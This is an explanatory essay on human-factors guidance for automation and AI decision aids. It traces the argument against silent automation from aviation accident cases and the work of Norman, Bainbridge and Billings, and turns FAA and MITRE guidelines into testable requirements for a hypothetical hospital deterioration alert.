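# Automation as a Visible Partner or an Unseen Controller: Human-Factors Guidance and AI Decision Support

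## Why automation that hides its work causes trouble

Automation is a device or system that performs on its own a function that a person used to perform. Examples include an autopilot that holds an aircraft's height and heading, and a controller that keeps a chemical tank at the right temperature. A decision aid is a system that supports a person's decision by supplying information, criticising a decision the person proposes, or recommending one. Examples include software that reads a patient's record and suggests a diagnosis, and a cockpit warning of high ground ahead. The user is the person who works with the aid and makes or supervises the decision, such as a pilot, doctor or air traffic controller.

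Human-factors researchers study how people and equipment work together. Since the 1980s many of them have argued that automation should let users see what it is doing and redirect it, because automation that works silently leaves people unprepared when it fails. They usually call such people "out of the loop", a term from control engineering. A control loop repeatedly compares the actual state of a system with the desired state and corrects the difference. A pilot flying by hand does this comparing and correcting. When an autopilot takes over that work, the pilot may after a while no longer follow what the system is doing well enough to step in.

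The founding cases come from cockpits and control rooms of the 1970s and 1980s, where machines mostly acted and seldom gave advice. Guidance on AI advice still relies on these cases, and their details matter more than the usual retellings suggest.

### Three cases from aviation

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that automated equipment worked well in normal conditions but gave people too little feedback. As a result, he argued, they had no information to act on when conditions went beyond what the equipment could handle. He was disagreeing with critics in the 1980s, who often blamed accidents in high-risk industries on "overautomation". Norman wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting, and it appeared in print in 1990.

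Norman's first case is a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. In his telling, the outer right engine slowly lost power, and the autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, leaving the crew too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the pilots regained control.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) differs from this account in finding that the crew knew about the engine. The flight engineer saw that its gauges did not respond to the throttle, told the captain that it had flamed out, and tried to restart it. But the crew did not notice how much correction the autopilot was applying. This autopilot could move the control surfaces on the wings but not the rudder, which is the proper remedy for a dead engine on one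 side. It therefore held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, by about 7 degrees at first, about 20 once the engine had died, and then 22.9, the most it could apply. The aircraft then began to roll to the right. The captain was watching the falling airspeed and did not have his hands on the wheel. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, about a minute later, the aircraft had banked 64 degrees.

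The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for being preoccupied with the engine and failing to monitor the flight instruments, and it named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. It thought the crew had "more than enough time" to react, and noted that the same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights without any upset. The case is therefore less clear-cut than Norman made it, but it still supports a narrower version of his claim, because the investigators also concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". A crew can know about a fault without knowing how close the automation is to its limit, so it is not enough for a system to announce the fault.

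The second case ended better. An airline captain voluntarily reported it to a NASA safety scheme in 1987. Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer, who managed the fuel, noticed that the level in the number 3 tank was dropping even though he was feeding all three engines from number 2. He couldn't explain it, but he mentioned it. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming off the wing, and the load was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been correcting for the growing imbalance, and neither pilot had noticed the wheel until the second officer spoke up.

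Norman's thesis depends on the third case, which involved no automation. In June 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod, killing the captain. The first officer had made nearly all the required callouts, including one that the aircraft was too low, and the captain had answered none of them. But the captain hardly ever answered callouts, so the first officer could infer nothing from his silence. The captain was also president of the airline, often flew low, and had just hired the first officer, who was in no position to press the point.

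Norman describes the captain as incapacitated, "possibly even dead from a heart attack". According to the Aviation Safety Network's summary, however, investigators could not establish conclusively why the crew failed to react, though they believed that the captain's physical condition had seriously impaired him and that poor crew coordination had contributed. A United Airlines simulator study, which Norman also cites, supports his point more firmly than the crash does. Captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other pilot needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

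### The first officer who talks

Norman proposes two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control of the aircraft to the autopilot. In the other, the captain hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. The two look much alike to the captain, who is no longer flying in either case. If fuel starts to leak, the autopilot compensates, and the crew finds out by chance. But the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more" and wonder aloud why.

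The first officer does not need to know the answer. In the real fuel leak, the second officer did not know it either, but his puzzled remark was enough to make the captain look. Norman thought that an experienced crew's informal chatter, without anyone planning it, keeps everyone up to date, trains newer members and helps the crew catch errors early.

Silent automation is automation that acts or compensates for trouble without telling the user in a way the user will notice. Making the information available somewhere is not enough. In both autopilot cases, the information was visible in the cockpit, because autopilots of that kind turn the same wheel that the pilots use. Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The second officer missed the wheel's position again, even though he had read the report of the original incident.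 Normal cockpit duties held his attention, and a slowly turning wheel is a weak cue.

Norman attributes the lack of good feedback partly to insensitivity among designers, but mainly to the fact that the automation itself does not need it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps the wings level has finished when the wings stay level, and reporting to the crew does not improve that performance. Equipment that never failed and could handle every situation would need neither the reports nor a crew. The reports become useful only when the equipment fails or something unexpected happens, and the engineer did not have those occasions in mind.

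### Less intelligent, or more

Norman thought the autopilots of his day were at an awkward intermediate level, capable enough to take over work that people used to do but not to handle every abnormality or keep up the kind of commentary a colleague provides. He concluded that automation should become either less intelligent or more so. He said little about the first option beyond suggesting that operators might sometimes do better if designers removed some of the existing automation, presumably because a person who has to make the corrections will feel them growing. He was more interested in the second option and, contrary to the usual complaint, argued that the automation of the 1980s was not powerful enough.

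Norman wanted automation intelligent enough to report when it is correcting more than usual. A simple feedback loop can't do this because it keeps the wings level without tracking how much correction that takes. The system needs a second process that monitors the first, which Norman calls "a monitoring of its own monitoring abilities". This is easy for any single quantity. A competent programmer could write a check for a steadily turning wheel or for fuel falling in the wrong tank. But the next accident will involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly, and Norman admitted that nobody knew how to solve the general problem.

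Nobody knew how to deliver such reports, either. The systems that existed in 1989 tended to give people too little information or too many unwelcome comments, and the common remedy of giving each instrument its own alarm made matters worse. Norman's paper therefore explains the problem better than it explains how to design a solution, as he acknowledges.

Johnson and Vera (2019) later made much the same point to AI researchers, arguing that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs collaborative skills, which they call "teaming intelligence". This separates skill at a task from skill at collaborating. An autopilot can become much better at flying without becoming any better at reporting to its users, who will then be less prepared for the rarer failures that remain. Language models have removed one old obstacle because they can put an observation into ordinary words. A system must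 still detect that something is wrong in a case no designer foresaw, and judge whether it is worth an interruption.

### What feedback cannot restore

The idea that automation can hide a failure predates 1989. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by working against the changes it causes, so that no trend appears until it is beyond control. People tend to get worse gradually under strain, and engineers had counted this "graceful degradation" among the advantages of humans over machines. Bainbridge thought designers should not copy it. She wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a machine that gets worse gradually is hard to monitor.

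Most of Bainbridge's paper, however, concerns problems that no display can solve. Designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and operators need to be more skilled than average at that moment because something has gone wrong. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge points out that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who has to act quickly on an alarm has no time to do this.

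Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Studies of vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. These problems get worse as the automation gets better, because operators get almost no practice when the system rarely fails. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

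Bainbridge also considered computers that advise operators. She argued that an operator who follows advice will react more slowly than one who works out the actions himself, and will get no practice in thinking. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the operator has no clear grounds for accepting or rejecting its decisions, and can at best judge whether they look broadly acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A doctor who has to approve the output of a diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors faces the same problem. If the operator must follow the details, Bainbridge argued, the computer has to decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. She cites a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators went on making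 the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

Norman's view later moved in this direction. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a talk on self-driving cars, Norman (2014) still asked for feedback, especially when the automation is near the limits of its ability, but he put at least as much weight on the finding that people cannot supervise for long periods with nothing to do. A pilot at cruising height may have several minutes to work out what has gone wrong, while a driver has one or two seconds. Norman proposed "collaboration, not supervision", in which the driver keeps deciding where to go, when to turn and how fast to travel, and the machine does the precise steering and braking. This requires much more of a designer than improving the display, because it changes the person's job.

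### From diagnosis to design principles

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Charles Billings of NASA Ames tried to turn such worries into principles for people who design, buy and fly airliners. He began from the premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight and must therefore be in command. The other principles follow from this one. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, either flying the aircraft or directing the people and machines that do. To be involved, the pilot must be informed. Because automation is fallible, the pilot must also be able to monitor it, and it must normally behave predictably so that the pilot can recognize a failure.

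Under two further principles, the automation should monitor the human, who is fallible too, and each party should know what the other is trying to do, because nobody can check an action without knowing its purpose. Billings based these principles on long observation of pilots and on accident reports, not on experiments comparing designs, and he described many elements of the document as arguable. The principles also depend on a premise about who is in command. Aviation law settles that question for aircraft, but the answer is less clear in many of the settings where people now use AI advice.

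Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduced the list to two properties that designers should build in from the start. Observability is how well users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the task. Directability is how easily users can change what the automation is doing when they see a need. Christoffersen and Woods also objected to the habit of blaming every poor result on "human error". In their view, many combinations of people and machines work adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with equipment that shows them little about what it is doing.

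The two properties help explain the China Airlines case. The aircraft was directable in the simple sense that the captain could disconnect the autopilot at any time, and he eventually did. But he had no noticeable reason to disconnect it three minutes earlier, with the rudder applied first, as his training manual recommended.

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, together with Woods and three other researchers, took the comparison with human colleagues further. They started from what they called joint activity, in which several people coordinate an extended set of actions, and listed four requirements for it:

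- The participants enter into a "basic compact", an agreement, often unspoken, to work together towards shared goals. Anyone who means to drop out has to signal it.
- They can predict one another's actions reasonably well.
- They can direct one another, so that each responds when another sees that conditions or priorities have changed.
- They maintain common ground: the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people or systems working together share and keep up to date.

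Common ground takes effort even among people with good equipment. During an army exercise the group had watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he telephoned to make sure.

From these requirements the group derived ten challenges for designers, in which they explicitly rejected the advice, sometimes given to developers, to build systems that people barely notice. They argued that people need a mental model of the machine as a participant in the work. If an autopilot invisibly corrects for ice on the wings until it nears its limit, the pilots take over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch. The group acknowledged that no automation then in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make with each other. They also noted that making a system adapt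 more to its user can make it harder for the user to predict.

### How well the argument holds up

Three cases that Norman chose himself cannot show how often silent compensation does harm. Nobody counted the flights that landed safely after an autopilot corrected for a fault without the crew noticing. One of the three cases involved no automation, another ended without a crash, and investigators mainly blamed the captain for the third.

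The safety record also counts against blaming automation itself. Billings reported that highly automated airliners with two pilots had been in service for ten years, during which accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen. Crashes in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground had dropped sharply since ground-proximity warnings arrived in 1975. Norman accepted the general improvement. He claimed that silent automation is worse than automation that keeps people informed, and either could still be better than no automation. The ground-proximity warning supports his claim, since its function is to alert the crew to something they have missed.

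The US Federal Aviation Administration reopened its policy on certifying autopilots after a run of incidents and accidents around the world (FAA, 1999). An FAA policy statement, ANM-99-01, describes a sequence much like the China Airlines dive of 1985: the autopilot gradually uses up its control authority without the crew noticing, then disconnects and leaves them with an aircraft that is out of trim and close to a stall. The certification standards of the time contained no detailed guidance on this. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) revised the rules on alerting and on what such systems must display, 21 years after the dive.

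Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested the masking claim more directly in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*. They put 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot met a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. Pilots noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds either way. They noticed the ice after an average of 78 seconds on autopilot and 70 by hand, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). The slowest detections are more worrying than the averages, because on autopilot 8 of the 20 pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with 2 of the 20 by hand.

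The cues explain much of this. The engine failure showed up on a gauge, and 13 of the 20 pilots on autopilot caught it there. None of them named the moving control column as the first sign. The ice did not show up on any display, so the column was the only early cue, and pilots who had their hands on it noticed the problem an average of 23 seconds sooner than those who did not. This fits Norman's diagnosis fairly well, because using the autopilot put pilots at no disadvantage when the instruments gave a clear sign. It also suggests that the problem may get worse, because newer aircraft are moving to electronic controls that stay still while the autopilot works, which removes even the faint cue that the crews in Norman's cases overlooked.

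In the same experiment, human pilots also compensated for a problem without mentioning it. Van den Eijkel and colleagues had told the pilots to speak as if a co-pilot were present and to call out anything unusual, which is nearly the role Norman imagined for a first officer who talks. Two of the pilots, flying by hand, still corrected for the ice until the stall, apparently without realising they were doing it. A study of twenty pilots in an unfamiliar type of aircraft cannot settle whether people notice problems sooner when flying by hand, and earlier experiments had conflicting results. People who actively controlled a simple tracking task noticed changes sooner than people who only watched. In simulators of large jets, the watchers noticed deviations sooner, possibly because flying by hand took up so much attention.

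None of this tests the more ambitious idea that a machine should behave like a colleague. One extra indicator on the panel might have revealed the ice. Norman would presumably reply, as he did in 1989, that an indicator for each fault covers only the faults someone has foreseen. No experiment here compares a panel of good indicators with a system that can report unforeseen faults.

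## Turning the guidance into requirements for one system

Billings, Klein and their colleagues described what a good automated colleague would be like. A hospital or an airline cannot put that description into a contract, because no test would show whether the supplier had met it. A requirement is a narrower statement about one system that a tester can find to be true or false.

Developers have mostly not turned this guidance into requirements for their systems. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) describe forty years of rich design guidance that has had no large-scale impact. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that AI developers often do not follow best practice in fitting systems to their users.

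### Ten challenges as demands on a decision aid

Klein and his colleagues wrote their ten challenges in 2004 for software agents and robots that work alongside people. Most of the challenges also apply to a system that only gives advice.

| Challenge | What it demands of a decision aid |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic compact | Works towards the user's goal, and signals when it can no longer do its part |
| 2. Adequate models | Tracks what the user is trying to do and whether the user is in difficulty |
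| 3. Predictability | Gives similar advice in similar cases, so that users know what to expect |
| 4. Directability | Lets the user change its priorities and limits while it is running |
| 5. Status and intentions | Shows what it is working on, what it can do and what it will do next |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Registers that the user has seen, rejected or postponed its advice |
| 7. Goal negotiation | Shows which goal it is pursuing and accepts a different one |
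| 8. Collaboration | Treats a plan as provisional, so that the user can change part of it |
| 9. Attention management | Points out what matters without burying it in minor messages |
| 10. Cost control | Saves the user more effort than it takes to read, answer and correct |

Some of the ten demands are easy to check. For example, a tester can see within minutes whether a user can change the aid's priorities. It is much harder to tell whether software adequately models a busy nurse's intentions, and the 2004 paper gives no measure for any of the ten. The demands also compete with one another. Showing status, negotiating goals and directing attention all take up the user's time, while another demand is to take up as little of that time as possible.

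### The FAA's automation guidelines

The FAA put many of the same ideas into numbered items for people who buy and build its equipment. Ahlstrom, Longo and Truitt (2001), in *Human Factors Design Guide Update (Report Number DOT/FAA/CT-96/01)*, rewrote a 1996 chapter that dealt only with maintenance. Several of the old guidelines rested on the personal experience of earlier authors, and the team deleted those it could not verify from published material. It then added more than 100 guidelines, drawing on 126 new sources, and sent the draft to FAA specialists and to Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who studied how people use automation.

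Each guideline contains either "shall" or "should". A "shall" comes from, or resembles, a statement in an authoritative source such as an FAA order or a military specification. A "should" is best practice that applies in most cases but may involve trade-offs. The label therefore reflects the authority of the source, not the strength of the evidence. Only one of the 34 items on decision aids is a "shall". It requires each element of an intelligent human-machine system to know what the other elements intend, and it is among the hardest items on the list to test. A contractor who read "shall" as compulsory and "should" as optional would have to meet this requirement but could leave out any signal that the aid is operating beyond its limits.

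The evidence behind the items is also thinner than 126 sources might suggest. For 18 of the first 23 decision-aid items, the only sources given for the guideline itself are earlier style guides or the US nuclear regulator's guidance. Five of the 23 matter most for AI advice:

- **When not to use an aid (5.14.2).** Designers should avoid aids where the solution is obvious, where one option clearly beats the rest, where there is too little time to act, where the user has no authority to decide, and for tasks at which people excel, such as adapting to novel situations.
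- **Data in place of commands (5.14.6).** The aid should supply material for a judgement, and the user should not have to carry out its orders.
- **A signal that a case is beyond the aid (5.14.14).**
- **Stated certainty (5.14.16).** The aid should say how certain its analysis is, and why.
- **Visible source data (5.14.17).** If the aid works from processed data, the user should be able to see or reach the data underneath and verify it.

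Item 5.14.2 is unusual because it applies before anyone builds the system. Even an accurate warning fails this item if it goes to a nurse who has no authority to summon help. The clause about tasks at which people excel is outdated, since it comes from a 1998 style guide and software has become far better at generalising. A buyer now has to find out for each task whether people or software do it better.

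### Where the items pull against each other

Under 5.14.22, an aid should present "no more information than is essential" for the task at hand, while under 5.14.17 the underlying data should be visible or accessible. Item 5.14.20 offers a compromise for explanations: a short one first, with more detail on request. This settles the screen layout, but a hurried user may never ask for the detail, and an aid can technically satisfy all three items even if nobody opens its source data.

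Two items also conflict on whether to repeat information. Under item 5.14.23, designers should not repeat information that is available elsewhere. But item 5.12.16, from the chapter's section on displays, calls for evidence from other sources to be as prominent as the automated cue, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's output without checking it against other evidence. A ward alert that left out the patient's pulse because the chart already shows it would comply with 5.14.23 but violate 5.12.16.

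Aids should also reduce the number of options (5.14.5) and rank those that remain (5.14.13). If a designer takes this far enough, the user sees a very short list with one recommendation at the top, which is hard to distinguish from the commands that 5.14.6 rules out. Deciding how far to go means choosing a level of automation, on a scale from no machine help to a machine that acts without the user. Users should decide when to use an aid (5.14.3), but the aid should notify them automatically when it predicts a problem (5.14.26).

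Ahlstrom and colleagues warned that guidelines that are best in one situation may not suit another, and told readers to use the chapter together with advice from a human-factors expert.

### Items that assume explicit rules

Several items fit only software that works by explicit rules, such as the "expert systems" of the 1980s and 1990s. Under these items, the user should be able to print out the rules, facts and hypotheses that the aid used (5.14.18), look up its procedures (5.14.19) and see a diagram of its network of rules (5.14.28). A learned model has no such rules to display, because it gets its behaviour from examples and stores it as a very large set of numerical weights. A language model can write a fluent rationale for its advice, but that rationale may not describe the computation that produced the advice.

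The signal that a case is beyond what the aid can handle is harder to provide, and more important. A rule-based program has nothing to report when none of its rules fits the case, but a learned model produces an output for almost any input, including the record of a patient unlike any in its training data. The designer therefore has to build the signal as a separate process that monitors the model, as Norman wanted for autopilots.

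In 2019, researchers at Microsoft published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, based on the premise that machine-learning systems can make mistakes. Under the first two, designers should make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. The guidelines predate the wide use of language-model assistants, and they include no thresholds for deciding whether a system meets them.

### Later editions

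The FAA catalogues the 2001 chapter as Ahlstrom, Longo and Truitt (2002) and marks it as superseded by its *Human Factors Design Standard*. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), the corresponding chapter of that standard, begins with the same definition and first item. The edition of the standard on the agency's website is still Ahlstrom (2016). The FAA describes the text as standards that replace earlier guidelines, and allows each programme to tailor them.

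A draft replacement for the automation chapter has existed since July 2021. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) dropped the print-out of rules and the diagram from the decision-aid items, but kept "no more information than is essential" and access to source data. It added, among other things, that aids that make predictions should show their statistical confidence, and that users should know what information an aid uses. Otherwise they may assume, for example, that it accounts for the weather when it does not.

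They also advised that an aid should offer a recommendation as long as it is at least 70% reliable, because research had found that alerts with 70 to 75% accuracy were more useful than none, particularly under high workload. Copying this threshold is risky when the events are rare. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 ward patients deteriorate. Software that never raised an alert would be right for 960 of them, or 96%. Software that caught 70% of the 40, and correctly raised no alert for 70% of the rest, would raise 28 true alerts and 288 false ones. Only about one alert in eleven would be true, although the software is 70% reliable both for patients who deteriorate and for those who don't. To be usable, a requirement has to specify which kind of error it limits.

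### MITRE's method

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, has worked out a procedure for getting from general advice to one system. McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, found that people who buy and build military systems were generally unfamiliar with the research. They screened 76 papers, summarised 39 of them and sorted the guidance into ten themes. Eight of these depend on the particular system:

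- observability
- predictability
- directability
- directing attention
- exploring the solution space, meaning that people and software compare several possible answers
- adaptability
- common ground
- calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the aid is in the case at hand

The remaining two, information presentation and the design process, are much the same everywhere.

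Eight themes may be too many for one interview, so the team proposed a triage that keeps three to five. A theme stays if it comes up constantly, it is hard to get right, or success depends on it. Some triage questions are about the technology. Software that moves something physical, such as a telescope, probably needs more attention to observability and directability than software that only plans.

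The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) sets out the remaining steps. Analysts interview at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. They prefer incidents to opinions, and ask about a time when the person was confused about what a system was doing or missed something important because it did not stand out. They also ask what the person would *not* want a digital colleague to do.

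The analysts then sort the answers by theme and write the requirements. They can start from a general requirement and make it specific. For an automated telescope, "the operator can redirect the automation's tasks" became two requirements, one for changing the scan pattern and one for intervening if the software starts to close the dome. They can also start from the interviews and write a "user story", which states who the user is, what they want and why.

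The general list does not work as a checklist. McDermott and colleagues state that its requirements may contradict each other, since no single system has to meet them all, and many combine several demands in one sentence. In July 2017 the team tried using its themes to evaluate a prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles. They found, for example, that plans the software had started by itself appeared on the screen without explanation, and users had to investigate why. Evaluators can therefore use the themes to find real faults, but the trial did not compare systems built by this method with systems built without it.

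The 2018 guide by McDermott and colleagues is still the one on MITRE's website. It is written for human-factors professionals, and many buyers do not employ any. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), by the SafeTeam Consortium, an EU-funded aviation project, describes a simpler method for people without that training. The method is meant to achieve 80% of the results at 20% of the cost. Users map the existing work, divide the tasks between people and software, and then look for risks in the proposed design. The method works better for changes to an existing system than for entirely new systems.

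### A hospital alert worked through

In a hypothetical hospital ward, software reads every patient's vital signs and blood results. It estimates each patient's risk of dying or needing an emergency transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and alerts the ward nurse when the risk is high. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and a real hospital would set its own from its records and interviews.

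Three roles are involved: the ward nurse, the doctor on call and the intensive-care team that responds to emergencies, so at least nine interviews are needed. MITRE's questions transfer easily, such as how far ahead users need to know and when their instruments give unreliable readings. A nurse might answer the second question by describing oxygen probes that slip off a finger, which leads to a user story: "As a ward nurse, I want to see the latest readings with the alert, so that I can check them at the bedside."

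Suppose that the triage leaves calibrated trust, observability and directing attention. Four general guidelines then become the following.

| General guideline | Requirement for this alert | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Signal when a case is beyond the aid (FAA 5.14.14) | The system shall show "no estimate" and the reason if a required reading is missing or over 8 hours old, or if the patient is pregnant or under 18 | No misses in 300 test records that call for the message; no more than 15 false messages in 300 that do not |
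| State certainty (FAA 5.14.16) | The system shall show the risk as under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% or over 30% | In each band, with at least 200 patients, the share who deteriorate falls within the band |
| Make source data accessible (FAA 5.14.17), but show only what is essential (5.14.22) | The first screen shall show the risk and the three readings that have changed most; one tap shall open all the readings used | 20 nurses view 10 alerts each, 5 of them with a planted faulty reading, and find at least 80 of the 100 faults within a minute; median time to read a sound alert is 15 seconds or less |
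| Direct attention early enough for the user to act (MITRE) | The system shall alert the nurse at least 2 hours before a death or emergency transfer | At least 60% of patients who deteriorate get an alert that early; at least 1 in 5 patients with an alert deteriorate |

Most of the pass marks come in pairs because a single one would be easy to game. Software that always showed "no estimate" would never miss a case that needed that message, and software that raised an alert for every patient would catch everyone who deteriorated.

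The first pass mark is fairly demanding, because a system that missed 1% of such cases would have only about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 300 test records without a miss. But the test covers only the reasons for "no estimate" that someone thought to list. The system will still give a confident estimate for a patient who is unusual in some other way, so the requirement does not solve Norman's general problem.

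The certainty bands need a trial in which the software runs in the background and staff do not see its output. Once nurses act on the alerts, some patients will recover because of them, and the software will seem to have overstated the risk. The trial also needs many patients in each band, because if the true rate is 20%, chance alone can easily move the observed rate among 200 patients by five or six percentage points.

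The requirement on source data addresses the conflict between brevity and access by measuring both. It also avoids a difficulty with learned models, since any software can list the readings that have changed most, but establishing which ones most influenced the model's estimate is much harder.

The thresholds for early warning are stricter than the 70% in the FAA draft. With 40 deteriorating patients in 1,000, a system that just met them would raise 24 true alerts and 96 false ones, so it would correctly raise no alert for 90% of the patients who stay well. The interviews can be used to find out whether nurses would put up with four false alerts for every true one. Even a system that meets all four requirements may not help patients, and only a test of staff and software working together can show whether it does.

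### What specifications tend to leave out

Requirements like the "no estimate" one are rare. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including the FAA standard, the MITRE guide and a NASA standard, and sorted them into 21 types. Only three were about a decision aid reporting its limits. NASA's version uses "shall", where the FAA's 2001 item used "should". A second collection, of 448 requirements from 19 other sources, had none, although 76 of the 448 came from healthcare. It also had few requirements for when something has gone wrong, with only one on recovering from failure and four on overriding the system or shutting it down.

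These counts are only a rough guide to decision aids. Mavridou and colleagues were interested in robots and chose not to search for "human-machine teaming", a term that would have brought in more advisory software. The counts also depend on how the requirements were sorted. The MITRE guide contains several about communicating limits, and some of them probably ended up under other headings.

The 21 types are still useful for checking a draft. For example, the four requirements for the ward alert don't cover how a nurse overrides or silences it, what staff should do when the software is down, or how anyone would notice that the nurse has more alerts than she can handle. Five specialists interviewed by Mavridou and colleagues all thought that monitoring the human side was essential but hard, because software can measure physical performance far more easily than a person's understanding.

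## Choosing whether the aid informs, criticises or recommends

When the hospital set the requirements for the ward alert, it assumed that the software would estimate a risk and show some readings, and that the nurse would decide what to do. It could instead have asked for software that recommends calling the intensive-care team, or software that waits until the nurse has a plan and then comments on it. All three designs could use the same risk model. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that the choice between them matters most when the software is wrong.

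### Four stages and ten levels

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. For an airline crew that cannot reach its destination, these stages are collecting weather reports and airport data, working out which airports the aircraft can safely reach, picking one, and flying there. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) stress that each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, software might collect every report and leave all the analysis to the crew.

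The best-known scale of levels is older. Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In paraphrase, it runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
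7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects the event for reporting.
10. It decides and acts alone.

Most decision aids sit at levels 2 to 4. Levels 8 and 9 come close to a definition of silent automation.

The scale covers choosing and acting, so it does not distinguish a raw weather report from a processed forecast. It also has no obvious place for a critiquing aid, which comments on the user's decision instead of proposing one first. Such an aid may analyse the situation as thoroughly as one that recommends, but the user still makes the first choice. A buyer therefore needs to specify the aid's role as well as its level on the scale.

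### One diversion, three roles

Suppose a passenger on an airliner collapses and the crew has to divert. Airport A is 20 minutes away, with a storm approaching. Airport B is 30 minutes away, in clear weather and close to a hospital. Airport C is 40 minutes away, also in clear weather, but an hour's drive from the nearest hospital.

With an aid that informs, the crew sees a table of the three airports, with flight time, remaining fuel, runway length, weather and distance to a hospital. The storm at A may appear in red. The aid does not rank the airports.

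A critiquing aid shows nothing until the captain enters a choice. If the captain picks A, the aid displays a message that the storm will probably arrive at about the same time as the aircraft, and that B is ten minutes further in clear weather. If the captain picks B, the aid displays no message.

An aid that recommends shows "Divert to B" as soon as the crew reports the emergency, perhaps with reasons underneath.

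Suppose that B closed its runway ten minutes ago and the software's data do not include the closure. Crews with the table will probably lean towards B, but they are still comparing airports and may call ahead before committing. A captain who enters B in the critiquing aid gets no comment and may take the silence for approval. The crew with the recommendation starts from B and has to think of a reason to doubt it.

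### Wrong advice about ice

Two aviation experiments tested what people do with wrong advice. One concerned ice, which can make either the wing or the tailplane stall. The remedies are nearly opposite. In a wing stall the pilot should push the nose down and add power, while in a tailplane stall the pilot should pull back and raise the flaps. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots in which 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, even though pilots often cannot see the tail.

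Bragg and colleagues were designing a system that would infer the effects of ice from how the aircraft was flying. It would switch on the de-icing equipment by itself, which put that task at a high level of automation. They had not decided what it should show a pilot close to a stall.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared an aid that informs with one that recommends. A status display showed pilots where ice was on the aircraft, and a command display showed them what to do about it. The study assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine, which had the status display, the command display or neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

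Both groups handled the ice better than the pilots without an aid when the displays were right, and worse when the displays were wrong. Wrong information was especially harmful on the command display and in icing conditions that the pilots did not know well. A status display leaves the pilot to work out the response, which presumably makes it easier to notice when the feel of the controls does not match the screen. A pilot who follows a wrong command may apply the remedy for the other kind of stall.

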